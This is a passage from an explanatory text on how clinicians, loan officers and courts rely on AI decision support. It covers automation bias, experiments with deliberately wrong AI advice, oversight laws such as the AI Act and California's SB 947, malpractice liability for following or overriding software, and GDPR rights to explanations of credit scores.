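The log of the missed bleed shows that the radiologist had the software's result on her screen, but not whether it influenced her. Ideally she would follow the software when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, which researchers call appropriate reliance. Over-reliance means following wrong outputs, and under-reliance means rejecting right ones. The tendency to over-rely on machines is called automation bias, and psychologists documented it in aviation long before hospitals used AI.

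### Counting both kinds of mistake

Suppose a radiologist reads 1,000 scans with software that answers yes or no and is right 900 times.

| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist follows it | 855 | 60 |
| Radiologist overrules it | 45 | 40 |
| Total | 900 | 100 |

Her over-reliance rate is 60 per cent (60 out of 100), and her under-reliance rate is 5 per cent (45 out of 900). She makes $855 + 40 = 895$ correct decisions, five fewer than the software would have made alone, because she corrects 40 of its mistakes but adds 45 of her own.

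If $a$ is the software's accuracy, $o$ her over-reliance rate and $u$ her under-reliance rate, then

$$\text{final accuracy} = a(1-u) + (1-a)(1-o)$$

and she improves on the software only if

$$\frac{1-o}{u} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

If software is right 90 per cent of the time, the person checking it raises average accuracy only if she overrules wrong outputs at more than nine times the rate at which she overrules right ones. She overrules 40 per cent of wrong outputs and 5 per cent of right ones, a ratio of eight, so her checks lower average accuracy. If the software were right 99 per cent of the time, she would need a ratio of more than 99, so raising average accuracy gets harder as the software improves. The check may still be worth having if she catches missed bleeds and her own mistakes only lead to unnecessary second scans.

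The table counts how often she agrees with the software, which isn't quite the same as how often she relies on it. If she reads the scan first and reaches the same answer, the software didn't influence her. To measure reliance, a researcher has to record her decision before and after she sees the output. Asking her how much it influenced her is a poor substitute. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* (Giorgetti, Contissa and Basile, 2025) cites a 2023 experiment in which doctors' reports of how much AI explanations had influenced them did not correlate with the actual influence.

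Good software also gives people little practice catching its mistakes. In the earlier example of 10,000 scans, only 5 of the 9,410 scans without an alarm showed a bleed. A radiologist who reads 20 such scans a day would see a wrong all-clear about once every 94 working days, and if she missed the bleed too, she might never find out.

### Explanations that make people more trusting

An explanation can increase users' trust in a system without helping them tell its right outputs from its wrong ones, though many people hope that explanations will help users spot mistakes.

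Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. Explainability therefore accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in trust (0.20 squared). Most of the studies measured trust with questionnaires, so the correlation reflects how much people trusted these systems, not whether they trusted the right outputs.

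Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had used AI to help decide a case against them. According to the ResponseSource press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, confidence in the reliability of the process rose from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale when participants received an explanation. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 when the explanation covered how the AI worked, and to 4.33 when it covered how the AI reached its recommendation.

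The researchers' claim that this is good news for the courts holds only if the rulings are right, which the reported results do not address. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 20 applicants, and explanations cut the share who appeal from 50 to 40 per cent. Two people who would have challenged a mistake now accept it. A useful explanation would make wrongly refused applicants more likely to appeal and those rightly refused less likely.

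The court study also suggests that trust rose largely because people felt respected, which accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the link between explanations and trust. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) uses the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman's distinction between performance trust, the belief that something is capable and reliable, and moral trust, the belief that it is sincere and ethical. A court that explains itself may deserve more moral trust, but treating people with respect is not evidence that the AI was right. The explanations in the court study seem to have raised both kinds of trust.

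Even a rise in users' accuracy does not show that explanations help them to spot mistakes. Here is the radiologist again, with two invented kinds of explanation:

| | Right outputs followed (of 900) | Wrong outputs followed (of 100) | Correct decisions (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 855 | 60 | 895 |
| Persuasive explanation | 891 | 80 | 911 |
| Useful explanation | 855 | 30 | 925 |

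The persuasive explanation makes her follow the software more often, even when it is wrong, but she makes 16 more correct decisions than before because the software is usually right. If the software were right only 600 times in 1,000, the same change in her habits would reduce her correct decisions from 730 to 674. Experimenters therefore have to report results for right and wrong outputs separately, or they will mistake a persuasive explanation for a useful one.

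### Experiments with wrong advice

Some experiments cannot reveal over-reliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) acknowledges that it covers only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. Anything that made participants follow the advice more often would have looked like an improvement.

The best-known experiment that did include wrong advice ran in 2022 and 2023 and is reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023). In it, 457 US hospital clinicians read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, they were right 73 per cent of the time. Each then saw predictions from a normal model and from one that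 the researchers had deliberately biased. About half also saw an image showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used.

| Clinicians' accuracy | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Normal model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The harm from the biased model far outweighed the benefit from the normal one. Explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 percentage points lost, which could easily be due to chance. They should have revealed the bias, because they showed that the model was using parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the disease. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had expected clinicians to notice this and stop relying on the model. So even an explanation that exposes a faulty model may not protect patients if the doctor doesn't act on it. However, the clinicians were answering an online survey and might have taken more care with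 real patients.

Newer evidence on explanations is not much more encouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent alone, 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction and 88.5 per cent when they also saw a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The neurosurgeons went through the three conditions in sequence, so some of the improvement may have come from looking at the scans again.

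Doctors did better at rejecting bad advice in a mock intensive care ward in London. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 38 physicians treated six simulated patients with sepsis, using a mannequin, paper charts and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician chose doses of two treatments, saw an AI recommendation, and could then change the doses. The researchers had written all six recommendations and made two of them dangerous. They also asked whether the physician would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

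The physicians would have stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations (about 63 of 76) and 29 per cent of the safe ones (about 44 of 152), so the over-reliance rate was 17 per cent and the under-reliance rate 29 per cent. The under-reliance is less of a concern because nobody knows the best dose for a given sepsis patient, and a doctor may have good reasons to prefer another safe one. The paper's summary gives a higher figure of 92 per cent for unsafe advice, but this includes physicians who asked for a senior opinion, while the 29 per cent for safe advice does not.

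A third of the recommendations in the experiment were unsafe. If only 1 in 100 were unsafe on a real ward and the physicians behaved the same way, out of every 1,000 recommendations they would stop about 8 of the 10 unsafe ones and 287 of the 990 safe ones. They might soon tire of stopping so many.

Festor and colleagues also measured how far each physician moved towards the advice:

$$\text{influence} = \frac{\text{final dose} - \text{first dose}}{\text{advised dose} - \text{first dose}}$$

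A physician who first chooses a dose of 0.10, sees a recommendation of 0.30 and settles on 0.15 has moved a quarter of the way to the recommendation. The fraction moved did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. Physicians may therefore reject a dangerous dose but still shift their own dose towards it, though a study of 38 people could easily miss a real difference.

The 19 physicians whose eye-tracking glasses worked looked at unsafe advice more often than at safe advice, but paid no extra attention to the explanations, the patient's chart or the monitor. They probably recognised the unsafe advice because it was extreme enough to look wrong by itself. The radiologist in the invented case was closer to the position of Jabbour's clinicians, because a low probability of a bleed doesn't look wrong without other evidence.

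### When the combination does worse than one of them alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' $g$, the difference between two average performances divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better ($g = -0.23$).

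People and AI together did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger of the two ($g = -0.54$), and better than the person alone when the person was stronger ($g = 0.46$). In one set of experiments, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy and the AI with 73 per cent, and together they reached 69 per cent. When the same researchers tested bird identification, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 and the two together 90. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. On that view, the radiologist has a reasonable chance of improving on the scan reader, but a loan officer who sees only a credit score has almost none.

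The newest replication covers generative AI and was largely carried out by AI agents, which searched for papers and extracted the numbers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. The pattern is the same: people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the comparisons included the AI working alone, so the 0.35 figure rests on much less evidence. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

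The 2024 analysis found no significant benefit from explanations, while the 2026 analysis links them to larger gains over people alone. Explanations may have improved, but merely persuading people to follow the AI would have the same effect if the AI was usually right, as in the radiologist's table. The 2026 analysis reports no such link for gains over whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. It also notes that experiments with explanations may differ in other ways from those without. Having the person and the AI do different parts of the work was linked to better results on both measures.

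### Legal duties to keep a person in charge

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Like the other high-risk duties, these do not apply yet.

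Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act's rule on automation bias is the first in EU law to name a cognitive bias. They doubt that it will work as written. The provider must make it possible for overseers to be aware of the bias, but automation bias also depends on how the deployer organises the work. For example, a software firm can put a warning on the screen but cannot reduce the number of scans a radiologist has to read. The Act does require deployers to choose competent overseers, but even a competent radiologist may not have enough time to check the system's output.

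Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that over-reliance is hard to prove, because someone has to know what the right decision would have been. A later scan may show this for the patient, but the rejected loan applicant never gets the chance to show that she would have repaid. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) similarly warns that traditional compliance tests cannot easily check whether oversight is effective.

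The experiments give little reason to think that awareness and the power to override are enough. Jabbour's clinicians were free to ignore the biased model and still lost 11 points of accuracy. Article 14 does not require deployers to measure how often their staff follow wrong outputs, though such a requirement would make it easier to enforce. It does require two people to check separately before anyone acts on a match from a remote biometric identification system, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. The value of the second person depends almost entirely on their independence. If each checker independently misses half of the false matches, a quarter get through, but if the second copies the first, half do. The rule does not cover medical scans or credit scores.

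California has passed SB 947, which the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026) described as the first law of its kind in the United States. From 1 July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 947*, 2026). If they rely primarily on one, a human must corroborate the decision, and employers may not use the output if the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. Each violation carries a civil penalty of $500.

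According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the California law required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation". The final text lets the reviewer use the same data as the system. Suppose a warehouse's software marks a worker as slow because her faulty scanner recorded only half of her parcels. A manager who checks the same records will also see only half of her parcels, and can honestly corroborate the dismissal. An independent investigation might have begun by asking her what happened. PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* (2026) says that a manager must back up the decision with other evidence, such as performance reviews, but this is only one of the options the law allows.

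PYMNTS also reports that another new Californian law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment. That would stop a hospital from sending patients home solely because the software recommended it. It is less clear what the law could do about a radiologist who signs every report herself and always agrees with the software.

### Four ways to reduce over-reliance

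Showing the AI's confidence is the easiest remedy, but it made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis. The way a system displays it may still matter. The software gave the man with the headache a 0.08 probability of a bleed, which the screen presented as "no alarm". If 1 scan in 100 shows a bleed and the software is well calibrated, his risk was eight times the average. A radiologist who read "eight times the average risk" would probably have looked again. This wording would need testing, because a warning that appears on too many scans would soon lose its effect.

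Deciding before seeing the output protects the user's independent judgment and provides the record needed to measure reliance. The intensive care physicians worked this way and stopped most of the dangerous advice, but no comparison group saw the advice first, so the order may not explain the result. Deciding first also takes more time, and people may cling to their first answer. The best scan reader in the Stockholm comparison found most of the bleeds that the on-call radiologist had missed, and a radiologist who never changed her mind would lose that benefit. For the loan officer, deciding first means reading the application before the score appears, which the bank's present procedure doesn't allow.

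Training on known errors would show radiologists the kinds of bleed the software tends to miss. Wood compares professionals who use opaque systems to handlers of working dogs, who have to know their own animal's strengths and limits. None of the experiments above tested such training directly, but the bird results offer some indirect support, since the people who knew the task better were the ones who gained from the AI. The training could also measure over-reliance. If a hospital mixes 50 of the software's known mistakes into a practice session and a radiologist follows 15 of them, her over-reliance rate is about 30 per cent, with a margin of error from 19 to 44 per cent. The hospital would have to repeat the exercise after major software updates.

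Researchers can test explanations in a similar way. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* secretly replaced the explanations in ten cases with scrambled ones. If doctors find a scrambled explanation as convincing as a real one, the real one isn't helping them judge the advice.

A system that abstains gives no answer when its confidence is low. Suppose the software in the first table abstains on the 150 scans where its confidence is lowest, and these include 60 of its 100 mistakes. The radiologist reads those scans unaided and gets 80 per cent right, so she makes 30 mistakes. If she accepts the software's answers on the other 850, which contain 40 mistakes, the total is 70, compared with 100 for the software alone and 105 when she checked everything. But if she also got only 60 per cent of the 150 scans right, she would make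 60 mistakes on them, and the total would be 100, no better than the software alone.

Abstaining has the strongest case of the four because it does not depend on a person noticing that a confident answer is wrong. It also divides the work, which both meta-analyses support. However, the 2024 one found only three experiments that divided the work in advance, and their gain was not statistically significant. If the software had been set to abstain between 0.05 and 0.30, the man's scan would have reached the radiologist with no result on the screen, though she might still have missed the bleed. Abstaining does nothing about mistakes the software makes with high confidence, so a hospital that chose this remedy would still need someone to reread a sample of the scans the software had confidently cleared.

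## Deciding whether to follow or override the system, and who is blamed for the result

A radiologist who relies on the scan reader sensibly will still get some scans wrong. If a patient sues, the court will ask whether she took reasonable care over his scan, and her average accuracy will hardly matter. Her decision to follow or override the software can turn out in four ways:

| | Output right | Output wrong |
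|---|---|---|
| She follows it | The patient gets the right diagnosis | Possible claim: should she have doubted the output? |
| She overrides it | Possible claim: did she have a good reason to reject it? | The patient gets the right diagnosis |

A clinician can follow or override the system, and either choice can turn out to be right or wrong. Of these four outcomes, normally only the two in which she is wrong lead to a claim. If she overrides 100 outputs in a year and is right about 90 of them, patients' lawyers will ask only about the other ten.

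### What counts as reasonable care

In English courts, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what she did. This is the Bolam test, named after a 1957 case. The *Bolitho* case of 1997 added that the medical opinion must withstand logical analysis. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that issues non-binding statements on new technology, applied these ordinary rules to harm involving AI.

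The standard of care depends on the profession, the task and the situation, according to *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a summary for the health sector by the law firm Clyde & Co. A doctor who does not understand a tool well enough will find it hard to show that she used it with reasonable care. For an opaque system, understanding it well enough can only sensibly mean knowing what it is for and where it tends to fail, since nobody could meet a stricter requirement.

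The taskforce also thinks a radiologist could be negligent for not using AI, if the software is good at finding tumours and she has no logical reason to ignore it. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (2026) argues more cautiously that better statistics alone cannot create a duty to use a system, and that doctors' duties should depend partly on whether their institution has endorsed it. This seems fairer to doctors, because the products in the Stockholm comparison differed widely in quality, and few radiologists could tell for themselves whether they had been offered a good one.

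NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the National Health Service in England, published guidance on AI in September 2026. The guidance tells clinicians always to check an AI result before making a clinical decision. A radiologist can do this by reading the scan. A doctor given a patient's sepsis score can examine the patient, but cannot check how the software arrived at the score.

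A doctor who follows wrong advice from the system is not automatically negligent. If it was reasonable to rely on the output, her lawyers will argue that she breached no duty. The hospital has a "non-delegable" duty, meaning that it stays responsible for the patient's care even if it gives part of the work to someone else. It is therefore unlikely to escape liability by blaming a defective tool. But this duty normally requires only reasonable care. If everyone at the hospital acted reasonably, the patient may have to sue the software's maker, and UK law, unlike the EU's new directive, does not clearly treat software on its own as a product.

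### Mock jurors and a missed bleed

In the United States, juries usually decide whether a doctor was negligent. In a study published in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2025, Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and his colleagues tested how AI might affect those verdicts. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, they recruited 1,334 US adults and divided them into groups of 652 and 682. One group read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, and the other about one who missed an abnormality in a patient's chest.

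Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes five versions of each case. One did not mention AI. In the others, the software had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned its error rate. These are the results for the bleed:

| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56% |
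| The AI missed the bleed too | 50.0% |
| The AI missed it too, with its false omission rate | About a third |
| The AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| The AI flagged the bleed, with its false discovery rate | 48.8% |

About 130 people read each version, so each figure has a margin of error of roughly 8 or 9 points. The difference between the first two rows could easily be due to chance, but the jump to 72.9 per cent probably isn't. A radiologist who overrides a correct alarm therefore seems worse off in front of a jury than one who had no software.

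The false discovery rate is the share of alarms that are wrong, which was 495 out of 590, or 84 per cent, in the earlier example of 10,000 scans. The false omission rate is the share of all-clears that are wrong, which was 5 out of 9,410. Bernstein suspects that people think of AI as magic, and sympathise more with the radiologist once they know that AI makes mistakes. This explanation makes sense for alarms, because overriding one looks less careless if many are false. It fits all-clears less well, because a low false omission rate makes the software look better. Perhaps participants reasoned that a bleed must have been hard to see if good software missed it too.

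The radiologist who sent the man with the headache home belongs in the second row, because his probability of 0.08 was too low to raise an alarm. If the hospital had left the threshold at 0.05, the same probability would have raised one, and she would belong in the fourth row if she had still missed the bleed. These participants would then have been much more likely to find against her because of a setting an administrator chose, even though her reading of the scan was no worse.

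The same team's next experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, varied how the radiologist used the AI. The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old man who arrives at a hospital with signs of a stroke. Doctors want to give him t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots but makes a bleed worse, so they order a CT scan first. The AI flags the scan, but the radiologist sees no bleed, and the drug leaves the patient with irreversible brain damage. Some participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, already knowing the AI's result. The rest read that he had interpreted it once without the AI and again with it.

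According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), 106 of 142 participants (74.7 per cent) sided with the patient after a single reading and 74 of 140 (52.9 per cent) after two. The second reading brought the figure back to about the level the team had found with no AI.

The second reading did nothing for the patient, because the radiologist made the same mistake twice. The experiment changed both the number of readings and whether the first came before the AI's result. The preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* acknowledges that the early, independent opinion may be what mattered. A hospital would need to know which change mattered, since reading every scan twice takes a lot of time. The experiment also doesn't show whether a second reading helps a radiologist when the software has missed the bleed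 too.

### Unusual advice, in the United States and Germany

AI advice about treatment, unlike an AI reading of a scan, can depart from normal practice. In 2019, the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen warned that US law favours standard care, so a doctor who followed unusual AI advice would run a greater risk of liability. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this on 2,000 US adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021).

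Each participant read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. The AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or a dose five times as large. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in the United States in 2023 and extended it to Germany. German courts routinely appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often decides the case, so the researchers asked 248 German physicians to play that expert. They also included 1,358 German laypeople to help separate the effect of profession from that of country.

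| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians | German laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

(The article prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

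All four groups gave their lowest average rating to a doctor who rejected standard advice. When the advice was unusual, they did not rate a doctor clearly higher for rejecting it than for accepting it, even though rejecting it meant providing standard care. In 2020, participants rated accepting the unusual dose half a point higher than rejecting it. These results give little support to Price and his colleagues' warning.

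Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that the US pattern has held over time, and the ratings did keep the same order, but the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points to 0.71. The two samples came from different survey companies, so the fall may not reflect a change in attitudes. Still, the smaller figure is the better one to use when advising doctors today.

The German physicians' ratings are harder to interpret. Tacconelli and colleagues think the physicians weighed both the AI's advice and standard care, as the US participants seemed to. But the physicians rated the two accepted doses almost identically, and the test for a combined effect of the two factors was not significant, so they may have cared only about whether the doctor followed the AI. The researchers call the physicians' ratings for accepting and rejecting the unusual dose equivalent, yet the data are compatible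 with an advantage of up to 0.67 points for accepting it, nearly as much as the 0.72-point penalty for rejecting standard advice. A larger group of physicians could settle this, preferably people who have served as court experts, since the physicians in this study came from four university hospitals and many may never have done so.

### From mock verdicts to real claims

These experiments are better evidence of the direction of an effect than of how often doctors would lose in court. Participants read a short description and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides and argue with one another. Jurors may also see the scan, which could hurt the radiologist's case. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on how hard it is to persuade jurors to excuse a trained specialist for missing something they can now see for themselves.

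The chemotherapy ratings are an even weaker guide to verdicts. Most averages are on the "reasonable" side of the scale, and nobody knows how many verdicts a difference of 0.7 points would change. Participants also knew that the patient had come to harm, so the experiments cannot show how often following or rejecting advice causes harm.

Few cases reach a verdict. In England, where judges rather than juries decide these cases, NHS Resolution reports that 99.8 per cent of clinical negligence cases did not go to trial in 2024–25. Tobia and colleagues point out that expected verdicts still matter because lawyers consider them when negotiating settlements. But settlements also depend on legal costs and on how much each side wants to avoid publicity, factors that mock jurors don't have to consider.

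NHS Resolution has received its first claims with AI as a possible factor, according to a September opinion article by Sokol, cited in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026). The article also reported referrals of doctors to the General Medical Council, the UK's medical regulator. In some of these claims, the hospital may have used AI without it affecting the diagnosis. There are also probably very few of them compared with the 15,236 new clinical claims in NHS Resolution's *Annual report and accounts 2025/26*. In its September guidance, NHS Resolution says that no relevant case law has yet clarified the standard of care for AI, and asks hospitals to report potential claims early.

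Canadian doctors seem to be at a similar stage. *Legal and Ethical Challenges in Integrating AI Into Clinical Practice* (2026) analyses 46 cases in which doctors asked their national defence organisation for advice about AI between March 2023 and February 2025. That is a small number for two years, since the organisation serves about 95 per cent of the country's practising physicians, and these were requests for advice rather than lawsuits.

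### The nearest person to blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

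One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control of the plane. They made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that accounts centred on those mistakes neglect the role of automation, which had left pilots with little practice for when they suddenly had to take over.

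The Medical Protection Society, which represents doctors accused of wrongdoing, similarly warned in 2026 that they could become a "liability sink" for mistakes made by AI, according to a news report reposted by Patient Safety Learning. The society's reason, according to New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI*, is that the law does not clearly define AI systems as products, so a doctor could end up with all the legal responsibility for a defective one. Radiologists disagree about who should be responsible when an AI system causes harm. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout* (2026), 41 per cent expected the radiologist to take responsibility, and another 41 per cent favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

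The society exists to defend doctors, and its warning needs some qualification. An NHS radiologist is unlikely to pay the compensation herself. NHS Resolution's indemnity covers negligence even if staff use AI in ways their hospital has not approved, though it does not pay to defend them against criminal charges over gross negligence. The radiologist is more at risk of an investigation by her regulator and damage to her reputation.

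Bernstein's experiments let participants blame only the radiologist, not the hospital or the software firm, so they cannot show whether jurors use doctors as a crumple zone. The Miami jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* could divide the blame, and it put a third on the company even though the driver had been careless. This suggests that jurors will blame others besides the person closest to the harm if they have the evidence and the option, though one verdict about a car proves little about hospitals.

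Rules that keep a person in charge can make the problem worse. If a hospital gives a radiologist too little time to check the software but requires her signature on every report, the signature mainly identifies someone to blame. An investigator should ask who set her workload and the software's alarm threshold before deciding how much she was at fault.

### Agreeing with the software to stay safe

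Doctors may accept alarms they think are wrong if overriding a correct one looks bad in court. This is defensive deference, a new form of the habit of ordering tests to avoid lawsuits. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of further tests.

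In the earlier example, 95 of the 590 alarms were right. Suppose the radiologist, using her own judgment, would correctly dismiss 450 of the false alarms but wrongly dismiss 5 of the real bleeds. If she accepts every alarm instead, 450 more patients without bleeds have follow-up tests and five more bleeds are found, or one for every 90 of those patients. When the follow-up is a second scan, that may well be worthwhile. For the stroke patient in the *Nature Health* case, however, accepting a false alarm would mean withholding t-PA, which helps only in the first few hours. None of these experiments asked mock jurors about a patient left disabled because a radiologist accepted a false alarm.

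Deference is not always the safer choice legally either. A doctor's risk of liability is roughly the chance that her decision does harm, multiplied by the chance that she is found liable if it does. Suppose she thinks that following the advice has a 10 per cent chance of harming the patient and overriding it a 2 per cent chance. Using the mock jurors' figures of 50 per cent after agreement and 72.9 per cent after an override, and assuming that every harmed patient sues, her risks are

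$$\text{follow: } 0.10 \times 0.50 = 5\% \qquad \text{override: } 0.02 \times 0.729 \approx 1.5\%$$

On these figures, overriding the system is legally safer for the doctor whenever it is at least about a third less likely to cause harm than following it. Fear of a lawsuit should therefore change a doctor's decision only when the two choices carry similar risks of harm, though a frightened doctor may not make this calculation.

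The loan officer has a stronger reason to defer, even though she is unlikely to be sued. If she overrides the score and approves a borrower who defaults, the bank can see that the decision was hers, but if she follows the score and rejects someone who would have repaid, nobody will find out that the score was wrong.

Pressure on doctors to follow the software may grow as it improves. Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau argued in 2019 that once machines clearly diagnose better than doctors, malpractice law will come to require their use, and that doctors may then lose the skills needed to catch the machines' mistakes. Tobia and colleagues also expect the legal incentive to accept AI advice to strengthen as its use becomes common, because people judge what is reasonable partly by what seems normal.

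Hospitals can reduce the pressure on radiologists to agree with the software by measuring its error rates on the hospital's own patients and keeping the results for each version. In Bernstein's bleed case, disclosing the false discovery rate removed the whole penalty for disagreeing with the AI. A radiologist can't use that defence if nobody has measured the rate.

### What to write down

NHS Resolution advises hospitals to keep records of how staff considered AI outputs and of any reasons for following or overriding them. For chatbots, Clyde & Co recommend that clinicians record why they used the tool, what they asked it, how they applied the answer to the particular patient and why they agreed with it. For the scan reader, two invented notes might look like this:

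| | Agreeing with an all-clear | Overriding an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| First reading, before the output | No bleed seen | No bleed seen |
| Output | 0.08, no alarm | 0.64, alarm on the left side |
| Reason | Fell today, so looked again along the skull; nothing there | Bright spot is calcium, unchanged since the 2027 scan |
| Next step | Home, with written advice to return if the headache gets worse | Second radiologist to read tonight |

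The hospital's log can record the output and the software version automatically, so she only has to write the rest. Her first reading is worth recording separately because it shows she formed her own opinion, which may be what impressed the mock jurors in the *Nature Health* experiment. Her reason should mention something about this patient or this scan, because a stock phrase such as "AI result considered" would prove nothing if it appeared on every report.

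A radiologist who reads 10,000 scans a year doesn't have time to write a full note on each one. She and the software will usually agree that a scan is clear, and then a line recording her first reading is enough. A written reason matters most when she overrides the software, changes her mind after seeing its output, or accepts a result close to the threshold. If she correctly dismissed all 495 false alarms in the example, she would have to explain about ten overrides a week.

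The doctor should write the note before anyone knows how the patient fares, and the system should save later additions as separate entries. An honest note can still hurt her. If she first wrote "possible bleed, left side" and dropped it after the software gave a probability of 0.08, the patient's lawyer will emphasize that. But the note may also be the only way for the hospital to learn that she had the right diagnosis before she saw the software's result.

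## Explaining a decision to the person it affects

The woman whose loan the bank refused knows only that her credit score was too low. To find out more, she can ask the bank, the scoring company or both. How much they have to tell her depends on which law applies and, under the GDPR, on whether the decision was automated.

### Asking for the data first

Article 15 of the GDPR lets her ask any company whether it holds personal data about her and demand a copy. The company normally has a month to reply and usually cannot charge. This is the best place to begin because the mistake may be in the data. In the eleven-number network, suppose that an income of 1 stands for €6,000 a month, a debt of 1 for €20,000 and a residence of 1 for 20 years. In the bank's data, she then earns €2,400 a month, owes €12,000 and has lived at her address for ten years. If she really earns €2,700, correcting that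 one figure lifts her above the cut-off without anyone having to explain the model.

If the figures are right, she needs Article 15(1)(h). It entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and about their significance and likely consequences. It refers to decisions covered by Article 22, which gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

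The bank will reply that the decision was not solely automated, because a loan officer signed the refusal. But according to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), the EU's data protection authorities have said that human involvement must be more than "a token review". An officer who sees only a score and applies a cut-off adds very little. The scoring company will reply that it did not refuse anyone a loan.

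### When a score counts as a decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with a scoring company's reply to a woman, OQ, who had failed to get a loan after the company sent a lender negative information about her. The company, SCHUFA, is Germany's best-known credit bureau and holds data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the German federation of consumer organisations (vzbv). SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its methods in broad terms. It refused to disclose which elements it had used or how it had weighted them, because these were trade secrets, and added that its customers made the actual decisions.

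The German court that referred the case saw a gap in the law. If the bank alone counts as making a decision, the bureau has no duty to explain its score. The bank has that duty but can't fulfil it, because it doesn't know how the bureau calculated the score. The person affected could then be unable to get an explanation from either.

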